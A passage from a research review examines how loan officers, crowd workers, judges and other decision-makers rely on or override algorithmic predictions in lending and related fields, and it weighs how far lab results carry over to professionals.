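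Some of the underwriters' poor decisions look deliberate. The lender competed with others for each loan. It required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win the deal had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that limit. Jansen and colleagues found that human-approved loans just below the limit went to riskier borrowers and carried unusually low interest rates. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

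This experiment compares underwriters with software, so it does not measure overrides, in which underwriters correct the software's decisions. Someone who makes worse decisions than a model can still improve the model's decisions by correcting a few of its mistakes, so the results from the car lender and the slider experiment can both be right. But an underwriter who bends the rules to win deals would have the same motive for overruling a model.

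*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) separated officers' use of recorded data from their use of soft information. Liu studied a large Chinese lender that had no model at the time. Its officers decided how much to lend after reading each borrower's file, and they could also telephone the borrower. Liu trained a model on part of a dataset of more than 30,000 loans, then tested a rule that gave larger loans to borrowers with a higher predicted chance of repaying. The rule would have raised profit by at least 38%.

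The model found 147 useful variables in the files, while each of the 28 officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to conspicuous bad news, such as an extreme figure in the accounts, reducing these borrowers' loans by more than the model's estimates justified. Such news appeared in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, so by itself it should multiply the estimated odds of default by about 1.8.

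Liu then trained further models to predict each officer's decisions from the recorded data. The part of a decision that these models could not predict was a strong predictor of how the loan turned out, so officers must have learned something outside the files. Officers also gathered more soft information after seeing conspicuous bad news. An override is thus more likely to be right after a telephone call than after a second reading of the same figures. This fits the losses in Zhejiang when officers asked for documents the model had already processed.

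### Discretion and bias

Discretion also lets officers treat groups of borrowers differently. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) studied a high-interest British lender that assigned new applicants to loan examiners in rotation. By comparing strict and lenient examiners, they estimated the profit on applicants who only just received a loan. Among these applicants, immigrants earned the lender £566 more than people born in Britain, and older applicants earned it £348 more than younger ones. The examiners had therefore held immigrants and older applicants to a higher standard. The study found no such difference between men and women.

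Prejudice is an unlikely explanation for the bias against immigrants and older applicants. The lender usually matched immigrants with examiners of the same nationality, and many examiners were older themselves. It judged examiners on whether customers defaulted on their first loan, but made most of its profit from customers who took out more loans. The examiners' decisions showed no evidence of bias when measured by first-loan defaults. The examiners were deciding by the measure their employer used, at the expense of immigrants, older applicants and the lender. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that decisions based on a model of long-run profit would have earned the lender over 30% more per applicant.

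Researchers writing on a World Bank blog linked American mortgage applications to the officers who handled them. Which officer handled an application helped explain rejections and interest rates, even after the researchers accounted for the borrower, loan, lender and place. Minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected by a minority officer than by a white one. White officers may be too harsh, minority officers may be too lenient, or officers may better understand applicants from similar backgrounds. Rejection rates alone cannot separate these explanations. Automated underwriting increased white officers' lending to minorities and reduced the advantage of having a minority officer.

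In Zhejiang, loan officers who shared a hometown with the borrower were more likely showing favouritism than using inside knowledge. Measured by profit, their terms did about one percentage point worse compared with the model's than other officers' terms did.

### How deliberate and how useful

Written reasons are the most direct evidence that officers deviate deliberately, although someone who has to write a reason may think of it only after deviating. The suppliers in the slider experiment could choose whether to record comments, and they were more likely to have commented during the previous year on the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model's limit.

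The American bank's managers were also very consistent. Harding and Vasconcelos trained fairly simple models on the bank's records and reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Leaving every scorecard rating unchanged would have matched fewer than two thirds of the managers' decisions on borrowers rated 9. No model could have predicted random changes so well, so most of the managers' departures followed a pattern.

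This consistency weakens the case for needing a manager, because the bank could build much of the pattern into its scorecard. It would still need some input from people, since the records included staff's assessments of matters such as how well a borrower's management had handled a downturn, although financial figures mattered more. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the managers' changes made the ratings more accurate, and only 359 defaults occurred. The changes may have reflected a bad habit, which a model could reproduce as easily as good judgement.

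Some departures look like noise. In Zhejiang, the terms officers set did worse by about 0.2 percentage points during the busiest hours and 0.4 points around holidays. Individual managers at the American bank had their own tendencies. When several suppliers with the slider dealt with the same customer in the same month, their adjustments varied by more than three times the average adjustment. Costello and colleagues take this to mean that suppliers were not just reacting to public information. Either private knowledge or personal habit could explain the variation.

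The Zhejiang officers' changes to the model's terms raised average profit per loan by 8.6%, from an estimated 12,109 yuan to 13,153 yuan. But their changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The average loan was also 27% larger than the model recommended, so the officers earned less per yuan of credit approved.

The estimate relies on a strong assumption by Chen and colleagues that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms. For applicants the model would have rejected, they assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average interest rate, with the same pattern of repayment. The calculation therefore tests how much the officers lent and at what interest rate, but not whether they were right to approve those applicants. Very few borrowers failed to repay what they had borrowed, which suggests that many of the approvals were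 sound. But the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and China has no personal bankruptcy, so a lender elsewhere might have lost more on the same borrowers.

There is good evidence that loan officers deliberately deviate from models at lenders that allow it. The evidence that they improve on the model is more limited, and is strongest for suppliers dealing with little-known private firms and for evaluators who disagreed selectively. A bank that wants these benefits has to give officers information the model lacks and reward them for loans that borrowers repay. The car lender's underwriters had discretion but also an incentive to win deals, and their decisions earned the lender less than the software's did.

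## Separating the person from the setting

Loan officers differ from crowd workers in experience and working conditions, and either difference could explain a gap in how much they rely on a model. To separate these explanations, researchers also need evidence on professionals in experiments and on laypeople making real decisions.

| | Online experiment | Real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Crowd workers judge old loans or check facts | Small investors choose loans with their own money |
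| Professionals | Loan specialists judge old loans; security officials make forecasts | Loan officers, judges and admissions officers do their jobs |

Testing only three of the four combinations of person (layperson or loan officer) and setting (experiment or real lending) is not enough to separate their effects, because the result can depend on which three are tested. Suppose crowd workers in an experiment switch to a model's answer 60% of the time when it conflicts with their first judgement, and loan officers at a bank switch 20% of the time. If loan officers in the same experiment switch 45% of the time, the person seems to account for 15 points of the gap and the setting for 25. But if laypeople making real loans switch 50% of the time, and the comparison uses them instead, the setting seems to account for only 10 points and the person for 30.

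Both calculations are correct. In this invented case, experience matters more at a bank than online, perhaps because an officer can use that experience when talking to an applicant. A researcher who lacked one of the four figures would find and report only one split.

### Loan specialists in an online experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong kept the setting close to that of a crowd study but used lending professionals as participants. In October and November 2024, they recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. About 64% came through LinkedIn and Indeed, 26% through Prolific and 9% through the freelancing site Upwork.

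The survey paid $16 to $40 before bonuses, so people had a reason to pretend to be loan officers. Dreyfuss and Hoong told Prolific users only that they needed more than a year of lending experience. They then excluded anyone who had taken the survey twice or failed an earlier screening. The rest had to confirm their years of work or their branch, or explain their decisions in terms a loan officer would use, such as collateral or the ratio of debt to income. In earlier pilots, Dreyfuss and Hoong tried Prolific users with backgrounds in accounting and business, but found that these users' industry knowledge and decisions differed too much from loan specialists'.

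Each specialist practised on ten old applications and then decided on 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. Each application listed the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. The specialists knew what share of applicants repaid on time and how well the model performed.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
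|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the model's full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model would have been right 82% of the time. The model's inputs included all the facts on the application and more. Once its score was known, a specialist's own judgement did not help predict whether the applicant would repay. By the benchmark for over-trust, the specialists should therefore have given their own judgement no weight.

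None of the applicants whom the model scored at 33 or lower repaid on time, yet specialists who saw the full score approved 13% of them. The specialists' own low estimates were a poor guide to repayment. When they worked without the model, they rejected almost every applicant they gave a 33% or lower chance of repaying, but about two fifths of these applicants repaid.

These professionals had no sales target, no auditor and no applicant to talk to, and they still departed from the model. The bank setting therefore can't fully explain such departures. Professional experience may not explain them either, because crowd workers also depart from the model.

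The groups can be compared by how much of the possible improvement each achieved. The full score raised the specialists' accuracy by 2 points out of a possible 14, or about a seventh. In He and colleagues' lending experiment, crowd workers given only the model's advice achieved about a fifth. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, crowd workers who saw the model's estimate from the start achieved about two thirds, but mostly by learning the default rate, which Dreyfuss and Hoong gave the specialists in advance. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, crowd workers made slightly worse loan decisions with the model. The specialists can therefore look more stubborn than laypeople, about the same, or more receptive, depending on the crowd study chosen.

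### Experience among the specialists

If lending experience makes people resist models, the most experienced specialists should have gained the least from this one. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that less experienced specialists were about 8 percentage points less accurate on their own and gained more from the model.

Their tables only weakly support this. On their own, the less experienced half were right 67.4% of the time and the more experienced half 68.5%, a gap of about one point. The 8-point gap seems to come from adding up coefficients in separate regressions for each half. The sums, 60.8% and 68.5%, describe accuracy on a reference loan rather than on the average loan. With the yes/no signal at 50, simple average accuracy rose by 6 points among the less experienced and 8 among the more experienced. Adjusting for which loans each person saw reverses the order, with gains of 7 and 4 points,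 but chance could easily produce that difference. All the participants had at least a year in the job, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with no experience.

Men and women differed more. The adjusted gain from the yes/no signal was 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women, but this was one of about ten such comparisons, so the difference might not appear in another sample. If it does, a crowd sample and a lending department could respond differently just because one has more women.

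At the end, the specialists chose what help they wanted for two further decisions. Sixty-nine chose the full score, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI. Of those who chose no AI, 40% had never used AI before, compared with 17% of those who chose the full score. Some of professionals' resistance to AI may therefore come from unfamiliarity, which would fade as more of the industry adopts it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also repeated their main analysis with only the 96 people from LinkedIn and Indeed. The yes/no signal still beat the application alone by 6 points. Its advantage over the full score was no longer statistically significant, and after adjustment for the loans it shrank from about 3 points to 2. The published averages imply that the other 53 people, from Prolific and Upwork, were right about 67% of the time on their own, compared with 68% for the 96. This doesn't prove the 53 were specialists,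 because an impostor who approved everyone would have scored about 66%.

### Why simpler signals helped with loans but not with facts

The yes/no signal helped even though it contains less information than the full score. It can do this by hiding a score only slightly above 50 from a specialist who would overreact to it. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application and will approve it only if the model gives at least a 65% chance of repayment. Since the bonus was the same for a correct approval and a correct rejection, the specialist should approve at anything above 50%. At a score of 55, the specialist wrongly rejects. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, the specialist has to judge by the typical applicant in that range, whose chance might be 80%, and so approves.

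Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such benefit among laypeople. In mid-2024, participants recruited on Prolific judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o, then a leading model. The same participants used several versions of the display, including one that showed the model's exact probability and another that showed one of only three values, roughly equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". They were about equally accurate with these two versions, and less accurate without the model.

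Like the loan specialists, these crowd workers gave the model too little weight. They would have been right more often if they had copied it when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem almost entirely to the workers' overconfidence in their own information, not to doubts about the AI. They estimate that at least 7.7% of the participants' wrong answers came from mistakes in combining that information with the AI's prediction. This is evidence against the idea that crowd workers typically defer to AI while professionals typically resist it.

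It would be tempting to conclude that simpler signals help professionals but not laypeople. The two experiments differ in too many other ways:

- The fact-checkers could add something. The best arrangement left uncertain statements to people and was more accurate than the model alone, whereas the loan specialists had nothing to add.
- The fact-checkers' simpler signal had three levels, and the loan specialists' had two.
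- Agarwal and colleagues showed every level as a percentage, so nobody received a plain "yes" or "no".

The theories behind the experiments also differ. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends on the probability on the screen, not on how the designer grouped the cases behind it. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this assumption fails when the person and the model use overlapping information. For example, the right decision for a loan specialist who sees "70%" depends on what the number represents. If it is the model's exact estimate, the specialist's reading of the same facts adds nothing. If it is the average for a group that runs from 55% to 85%, the specialist's reading helps to place the applicant within that range.

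To find out whether the people or the task made the difference, researchers would have to give both kinds of participant both tasks.

### The same questions for laypeople and professionals

In 2016, researchers gave the same four questions to 301 Mechanical Turk workers and 70 professionals in US national security. Participants estimated the weight of a man in a photograph and the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars that year. They also answered two questions closer to the professionals' work, about whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack and whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017.

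Participants answered, received advice and answered again. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Crowd workers gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whatever its stated source, less than the 30% typical of earlier research on advice. On the three forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate when they believed the advice came from people, but the crowd workers were more accurate when both groups believed it came from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored it.

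This is the clearest evidence that professionals resist machine predictions more than laypeople do in a similar setting. The professionals also discounted human advice, which suggests that their resistance has little to do with machines. Loan officers might be just as reluctant to follow a panel of experienced colleagues as a bank's model.

Several things besides expertise could have contributed. The professionals were almost all men and could win an iPad, while the crowd workers were about half women and could win $10. The professionals may have known things about sanctions or Brexit that justified ignoring advice, but the main test combined all four questions, including the two outside their field. The professionals were not full-time forecasters. They rated how often their job required forecasts at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with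 2.3 for the crowd workers.

An experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong could have provided a similar comparison for lending. When they registered it with the AEA RCT Registry (2024), a public record of planned trials in economics, they planned to recruit "other participants" as well as loan officers. They also considered giving a random selection of the other participants some training in underwriting. Their paper reports only on the loan officers. The training would have let researchers measure how a short course affects reliance on AI, although no course can reproduce 12 years in the job.

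### The same profession on paper and at work

Comparing professionals in an experiment with professionals at work changes the setting but not the kind of person. In 1975, Ebbesen and Konecni made this comparison with San Diego judges who set bail. In the experiment, which used written cases, the judges paid most attention to a defendant's ties to the community. In court, those ties had little direct influence, and bail mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

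The result is relevant to any experiment that gives professionals written cases, even though no machine was involved. The judges seemed to decide more independently on paper than in court. If loan officers are similar, an online experiment could exaggerate how often they depart from a recommendation at work, where time is short and following the recommendation is easy to defend. The court results are harder to interpret, though, because a prosecutor may already have considered the defendant's ties before making a recommendation. In a written case, researchers can vary each fact separately.

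*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a machine's score influences professionals in their ordinary work. Admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score to display. This let them test the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a worse prediction.

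Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.1 points, which would increase an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect more convincingly than a moderate one.

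If officers relied heavily on the scores, a wider gap between the two models' scores should have had a larger effect. The paper's breakdown by size of gap gives some effects the wrong sign, but they can be recalculated from the admission rates beside them. The higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 percentage points when the scores were three apart and lowered them by about 4.3 percentage points when they were five apart, a pattern that officers who followed the scores would not produce.

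Lee and colleagues varied which score officers saw, but every application had one, so the experiment cannot show whether having a score changes decisions. The officers also read essays and letters of recommendation that the models had used only in part or not at all. The university intended the score mainly to help officers decide which applications to read first and set no cut-off, whereas a lender's red light has much more force. Nobody has given the same applications to crowd workers, who might also have ignored a difference that averaged only two points on a ten-point scale.

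Other professionals do respond to scores at work. Lee and colleagues cite research on judges in Virginia, who gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of a different score, used for pretrial release decisions, giving judges the score had little overall effect. Staff who screened child welfare calls were less likely to follow a displayed score when it was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Professional status alone does not predict whether someone will follow a model.

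### Laypeople with their own money

The remaining combination is laypeople making real decisions. On the American lending site Prosper, members of the public could put as little as $50 towards a stranger's loan. Most had little lending experience and no training. In the site's early years, they bid against each other on the interest rate, and a typical loan had 60 lenders.

These investors also saw a simple machine prediction. Prosper used a statistical model's credit score to sort borrowers into seven grades, and showed investors the grade but not the score. Investors could also read about each borrower's finances and the borrower's explanation of why they needed the money, and sometimes see a photograph.

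Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, had access to borrowers' exact credit scores, while investors saw only a grade. They found that the interest rates set by the bidding predicted default 45% more accurately than the exact scores did. Within a single grade, borrowers with the highest scores paid about 1.4 percentage points less interest than those with the lowest. Investors had inferred about a third of the difference in creditworthiness that the grade concealed. They relied more on soft or unusual information, such as the borrower's own account, when judging weaker borrowers.

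Laypeople with money at stake can therefore usefully go well beyond a machine's grade. But an interest rate combines many people's decisions, so the results from Iyer and colleagues are evidence about the market and don't show how far any individual investor relied on the grade. If 60 people made independent errors of about 20 percentage points each, the average of their estimates would typically be off by less than 3 points. An auction is not a simple average, but it has some of the same advantage, because a few well-informed bidders can move the price while the rest follow the grade.

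Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, trained a model on Prosper loans from 2007 and 2008, about a third of which had ended in default. The model predicted default more accurately than the interest rates investors set, even though it used less information. Its advantage was greatest for risky loans.

Fu and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to the auction. If an investor overestimated a loan's risk and asked for a high rate, others could offer a lower one, but nobody could bid the rate back up when an investor underestimated the risk. The most optimistic investors therefore set the price, and their mistakes cost most on loans that often failed. Part of what looks like poor lay judgement was a result of this setting, and an experienced loan officer bidding in the same auction could have lost loans to these investors.

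The investors never saw this model's predictions, so the study compares them with the model but does not measure how much they would rely on it. There is less direct evidence on laypeople making real decisions with a model's advice than on any of the other three combinations.

### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of the person from that of the setting, an experiment could give crowd workers and loan officers the same past loan applications, model and screen. Each participant would decide alone, then again after seeing the model's recommendation. The researchers would randomly assign participants within each group to different conditions.

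| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Compare crowd workers with loan officers, and train a random half of the crowd workers |
| Private information | Let half of each group hear an interview with the applicant that the model has not used |
| Accountability | Make half of each group defend some of their decisions to a reviewer who can reduce their pay |
| Pay | Pay half of each group for correct decisions, and the other half a share of the profit on the loans they approve |

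Researchers could use the results to divide a gap like the 40 points in the invented example among its causes. Crowd workers might switch to the model's answer 60% of the time, and loan officers in identical conditions 45%. The interview might then lower the officers' figure to 30%, the reviewer might raise it to 35% because following the model feels safer, and the profit share might lower it to 20%. Expertise, private information and pay would each account for 15 points of the gap, and accountability for minus 5. The researchers would have to test the conditions in different combinations, because a reviewer might have a different effect on officers who had heard the interview.

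The researchers would need to measure both how often people overruled the model and whether they were right each time, since the interview should make people overrule it more often only if it tells them something useful. If crowd workers and officers used the interview equally well, the officers' advantage at a bank would come from their access to applicants. If only the officers used it well, their experience would matter too.

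Parts of this experiment exist or are under way. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that they are running further experiments in which people have information the model lacks, such as interviews. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes a plan for a separate trial that would recruit 200 to 300 lending professionals and adapt the model's signal to each person's earlier decisions. The trial would measure differences between professionals but would include no lay group.

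Chan (2026) tested the effect of pay in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers, assessing real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's default predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. Pay can therefore change what people choose to know about a model before deciding whether to follow it. Instructions also matter. In the field experiment that Lu described to ASU News, loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI.

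The main obstacle is the number of loan officers needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups that switch about half the time, researchers need roughly 400 independent decisions from each group. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so in practice they need more. If each participant disagrees with the model on 20 loans, and any two of those decisions have a correlation of 0.2, they need about 96 people in each group. To reach 20 disagreements, participants who disagreed with the model a third of the time would each have to judge 60 loans, about as many as Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists judged in an hour.

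That would be enough to compare crowd workers with loan officers. To find out whether a reviewer changes officers' behaviour by 10 points more than crowd workers', the researchers would need 768 people, four times as many. Half would be loan officers, more than two and a half times as many as Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited. The interviews would also have to come from a lender that had recorded them and knew which borrowers had repaid.

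Even then, a reviewer in an experiment cannot threaten anyone's career. The last step would have to take place at a bank, with the same officers judging old files under experimental conditions and new applications in their normal work. For a random selection of the new applications, the bank could withhold the model's recommendation until the officer had made a first decision. If the researchers matched the kinds of loan and the information available, any remaining difference in reliance between the two settings would come from the parts of the job that an experiment cannot reproduce.

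## Which conclusions carry over to professionals

Until someone runs the missing experiment, researchers have to decide which results from crowd workers also apply to loan officers. Much of the argument concerns criminal courts, since crowd workers have also stood in for judges in experiments.

### The case against crowd workers

In *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, Lurie and Mulligan (2020) object to experiments in which crowd workers read a few sentences about a defendant, see a risk score and decide what a court should do. The work they criticize includes the 2019 paper in which Green and Chen also reported their lending experiment.

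Lurie and Mulligan assume that crowd workers' behaviour is "almost certainly not what judges do in practice". Researchers copy the software with some care but leave out the training, professional identity and workplace of the person who uses it. Judges in one ethnographic study resisted risk scores partly because they distrusted opaque commercial products. Crowd workers are also unlikely to share whatever professional norms led the judges in Virginia to be lenient to young defendants. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites research in which professionals had difficulty fitting AI into their routines, a problem that someone doing a task for the first time cannot have.

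Some of this evidence is a reason to doubt experiments that use written cases, whoever takes part. The San Diego judges weighed bail cases differently on paper and in court, so an experiment that gave written cases to real judges would also have been misleading. Even if judges and crowd workers make different decisions, a risk score may change both groups' decisions by the same amount. Lurie and Mulligan give reasons to expect the two groups to respond differently, but those reasons matter more for some questions than for others. For example, a judge's views on youth would matter little in an experiment on whether people misread a badly labelled scale.

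Their next premise is that the experiments treat a judge's decision as a prediction. They call this an example of the "framing trap", a term from Selbst and colleagues for failing to model the whole system in which a value such as fairness must be achieved. If researchers score decisions by whether defendants reoffend, a judge who knowingly takes a risk on a 19-year-old appears mistaken. A loan officer who approves a risky applicant under a scheme meant to help poor households appears mistaken in the same way.

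Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, published after this criticism, partly addresses it by measuring decisions as well as risk estimates and giving participants an aim besides repayment. But participants read about that aim in a tutorial, which is very different from being responsible for it. Recruiting professionals does not solve the problem either, since Dreyfuss and Hoong paid their loan specialists only for decisions that matched repayment outcomes.

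Lurie and Mulligan argue that evidence from cheap crowd studies may mislead policymakers. They compare these studies to drug trials that recruited only men because testing on women was more complicated. They add that researchers who study doctors often have to pay them and win their trust first, and so must show that the work is worth doing.

Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, because institutions may go on using an untested system in the meantime. Drug developers often test a new drug on a few healthy volunteers before giving it to patients, without treating the early results as proof of a cure. Evidence from crowd workers is dangerous mainly when researchers claim too much for it. Lurie and Mulligan doubt that a caveat is enough, and they have a point. In the summary of their 2021 paper, Green and Chen present a simulated 8.3% cut in government aid as a result, although their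 participants had no aid to give, and they add the condition "if these observed behaviors occur in practice" two sentences later.

### The case for them

Green and Chen do not claim that laypeople decide as experts do, but in the 2021 paper they defend lay experiments on other grounds.

One reason to think results from crowd workers carry over to professionals is that they have matched what judges do. In earlier experiments, crowd workers responded to risk scores in racially biased ways, and studies of real courts have found similar patterns among judges. In another experiment, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one.

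But two groups can reach similar decisions for different reasons. Green and Chen point out that the sentencing experiment cannot show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk. Green and Chen designed their own experiment to separate these two effects, so the judges' results cannot confirm its main finding. The matching results also come from courts rather than banks, and Green and Chen cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do.

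Green and Chen also see trials with laypeople as the first of three stages in catching a system's faults. Researchers would next test the system with professionals in an experiment, and then study how professionals use it at work.

The usefulness of a lay trial depends on how often it flags harmless systems and misses harmful ones. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed systems would make loan officers' decisions worse, and a crowd trial flags 21 of these 30 and 14 of the 70 harmless ones. A flagged system then has a 60% chance of being harmful (21 of 35), and an unflagged one has a 14% chance (9 of 65). With these invented rates, the trial is a useful screen, but a bank should not approve a system just because the trial didn't flag it. If the trial flagged harmful and harmless systems equally often, it would be useless. Researchers can learn the true rates only by testing the same systems on professionals,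 and Green and Chen note that studies of practitioners can check the validity of lay experiments in this way.

### Do financial professionals share lay biases?

Green and Chen's remaining premise is that professionals have many of the same biases as everyone else. They cite research in which judges were prone to cognitive and racial biases, and in which financial professionals showed loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and priming effects (being influenced by an idea brought to mind before a decision). In some of these studies, professionals showed a stronger bias than laypeople, so a crowd experiment might find the right direction of a bias but understate its size in professionals.

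In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) asked financial professionals to think about either a stock-market boom or a crash. Those who thought about a crash were substantially more fearful and took fewer risks. In *Countercyclical risk aversion*, Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann tested whether the result extended to students. The scenarios had no effect on how much the students invested, and the students showed no systematic emotional reaction.

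A crash may frighten people whose jobs depend on markets but mean little to a student, in which case a lay experiment would miss an effect that exists among professionals. Or the original result may be fragile, as many priming results have turned out to be, which would make it poor evidence that professionals have the bias at all. Neither possibility supports the premise that financial professionals respond to priming as laypeople do.

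Even when professionals and laypeople perform alike in an experiment, they may differ at work. In *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, Bao, Corgnet and colleagues gave four forecasting tasks to university students and to professionals with the CFA qualification in investment analysis. The tasks ranged from simple laboratory exercises to predictions about real markets over time. The groups performed similarly in the most artificial tasks, but the professionals did better in the field. An experiment that describes a loan with only seven facts could similarly hide a difference between loan officers and crowd workers, because it gives the officers little chance to use what they know.

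*Experimenting with Financial Professionals* (Huber, König-Kersting and Marini, 2025) reviews 40 studies that compared finance professionals with other groups in areas such as risk, asset markets and forecasting. But even if both groups share a bias, that does not show that they use AI in the same way. A loan officer and a crowd worker may dislike losses equally yet rely on a model to different degrees, because the officer has met the applicant.

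### What each kind of conclusion needs

Some conclusions from a crowd experiment need much less support than others before they apply to loan officers.

| Conclusion from a crowd experiment | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| An effect can occur | Nothing about officers, if the claim is about people in general |
| A mechanism operates | Officers have the beliefs or motives that the mechanism acts on |
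| An effect has a certain direction | Officers do not, on balance, respond the opposite way |
| An effect has a certain size | The people, task, setting and measure all match |
| One interface is better than another | The advantage has the same cause at the bank, and the bank judges success in the same way |
| A deployed system will do good | Real decisions have better results, including for the people they affect |

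**An effect can occur.** Green and Chen's 2021 experiment tested the assumption that people who predict risk better will necessarily make better decisions. One sound counterexample refutes that assumption, even if it comes from crowd workers. After such a result, supporters of a lending model need evidence that loan officers in particular will turn better predictions into better decisions. The experiment does not show that officers will fail to do so.

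**A mechanism operates.** Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, developed a theory of how people revise their beliefs about groups after seeing a prediction, and tested it on crowd workers. Suppose a loan officer believes that one group of borrowers defaults 10 percentage points more often than another, when the true difference is 2. A model that ignores group membership can correct the officer's view of the average risk but contains no information about the difference, so the officer's estimates stay 10 points apart. If the model makes a separate prediction for each group, the gap becomes

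(1 − w) × believed gap + w × gap in the data

where w is the weight the officer gives to the prediction. A rational officer gives it more weight when it rests on more data, or when the officer is less sure of the original belief. With w at 0.75, the expected gap is (0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 2), or 4 points. If the software decided alone, the gap would be 0 when it ignored the group and about 2 when it did not. Removing the group from the model therefore makes the software's decisions more equal but can leave the officer's less so.

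In the experiment, 1,241 people on Prolific made 14,248 guesses about how others had scored on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with an average score for similar people. Some participants received averages that combined men and women, and others received separate averages for each gender. Women had scored higher on the test. As the theory predicts, participants who saw combined averages guessed that women had done worse than men, and this difference disappeared with separate averages.

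Gillis and colleagues found that participants given combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. The overall gender gap in ratings came from participants misjudging how education relates to scores among men and women. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Crowd workers are a reasonable sample for this test because the theory is about anyone who learns from a prediction. To apply the theory to a bank, researchers would need to know whether its loan officers hold exaggerated beliefs about a group. The examiners at the British high-interest lender held immigrants to a higher standard because the lender judged examiners on first-loan defaults, so better predictions of those defaults would not have removed the bias.

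*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) generalizes more boldly from laypeople to professionals. It studies how people's acceptance of an AI system's advice changes when the system sometimes declines to give any. Among online participants making financial decisions, the effect depended on how expert they felt. The paper infers that the same mechanism is likely to operate among qualified experts, since they differ from novices most clearly in perceived expertise. But a loan officer may have good grounds for feeling expert, while a layperson who feels that way may just be overconfident. The paper also acknowledges that expertise may vary less within a profession. If every officer in a department feels expert, comparing them may show no effect even if the mechanism exists.

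**The direction of an effect may carry over.** A model's help made both Green and Chen's crowd workers in 2019 and Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists more accurate. Both groups were less accurate than the model and had no extra information, so moving towards its predictions usually helped. A bank can check whether its own officers are in that position by comparing their unaided decisions with the model's. If the officers have information about applicants that the model lacks, moving towards its predictions could make them less accurate.

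**The size of an effect may not carry over to professionals.** *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared crowd workers with COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that American courts use, on the same 1,000 defendants. When the workers predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested for any crime and learned the answer each time, they were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. When they predicted only violent crime, still with feedback, the figures were 83% and 89%. Without feedback on violent crime, the workers fell to 60%, against the same 89% for COMPAS. The software's lead therefore grew from 1 point to 6 and then to 29 with the same kind of participants and the same defendants, and replacing the crowd workers with judges could change it again.

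**One interface is better than another.** In Lin and colleagues' experiment, feedback raised accuracy in predicting violent crime from 60% to 83%. Feedback had lowered the average score in Green and Chen's lending experiment, even though both samples came from Mechanical Turk. Lin and colleagues' participants worked without a model and greatly overestimated the risk of violent crime, so they learned from the feedback to predict it less often. In the lending experiment, participants had probably already learned from the model's estimates how often borrowers default.

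The studies also used different measures. Lin and colleagues counted whether an answer fell on the right side of 50%, so changing a 20% estimate to 0% doesn't change the score. Green and Chen's formula penalises that change if 20% was right. A bank that only approves or rejects loans might therefore rank the two interfaces differently from one that uses the estimates to set interest rates.

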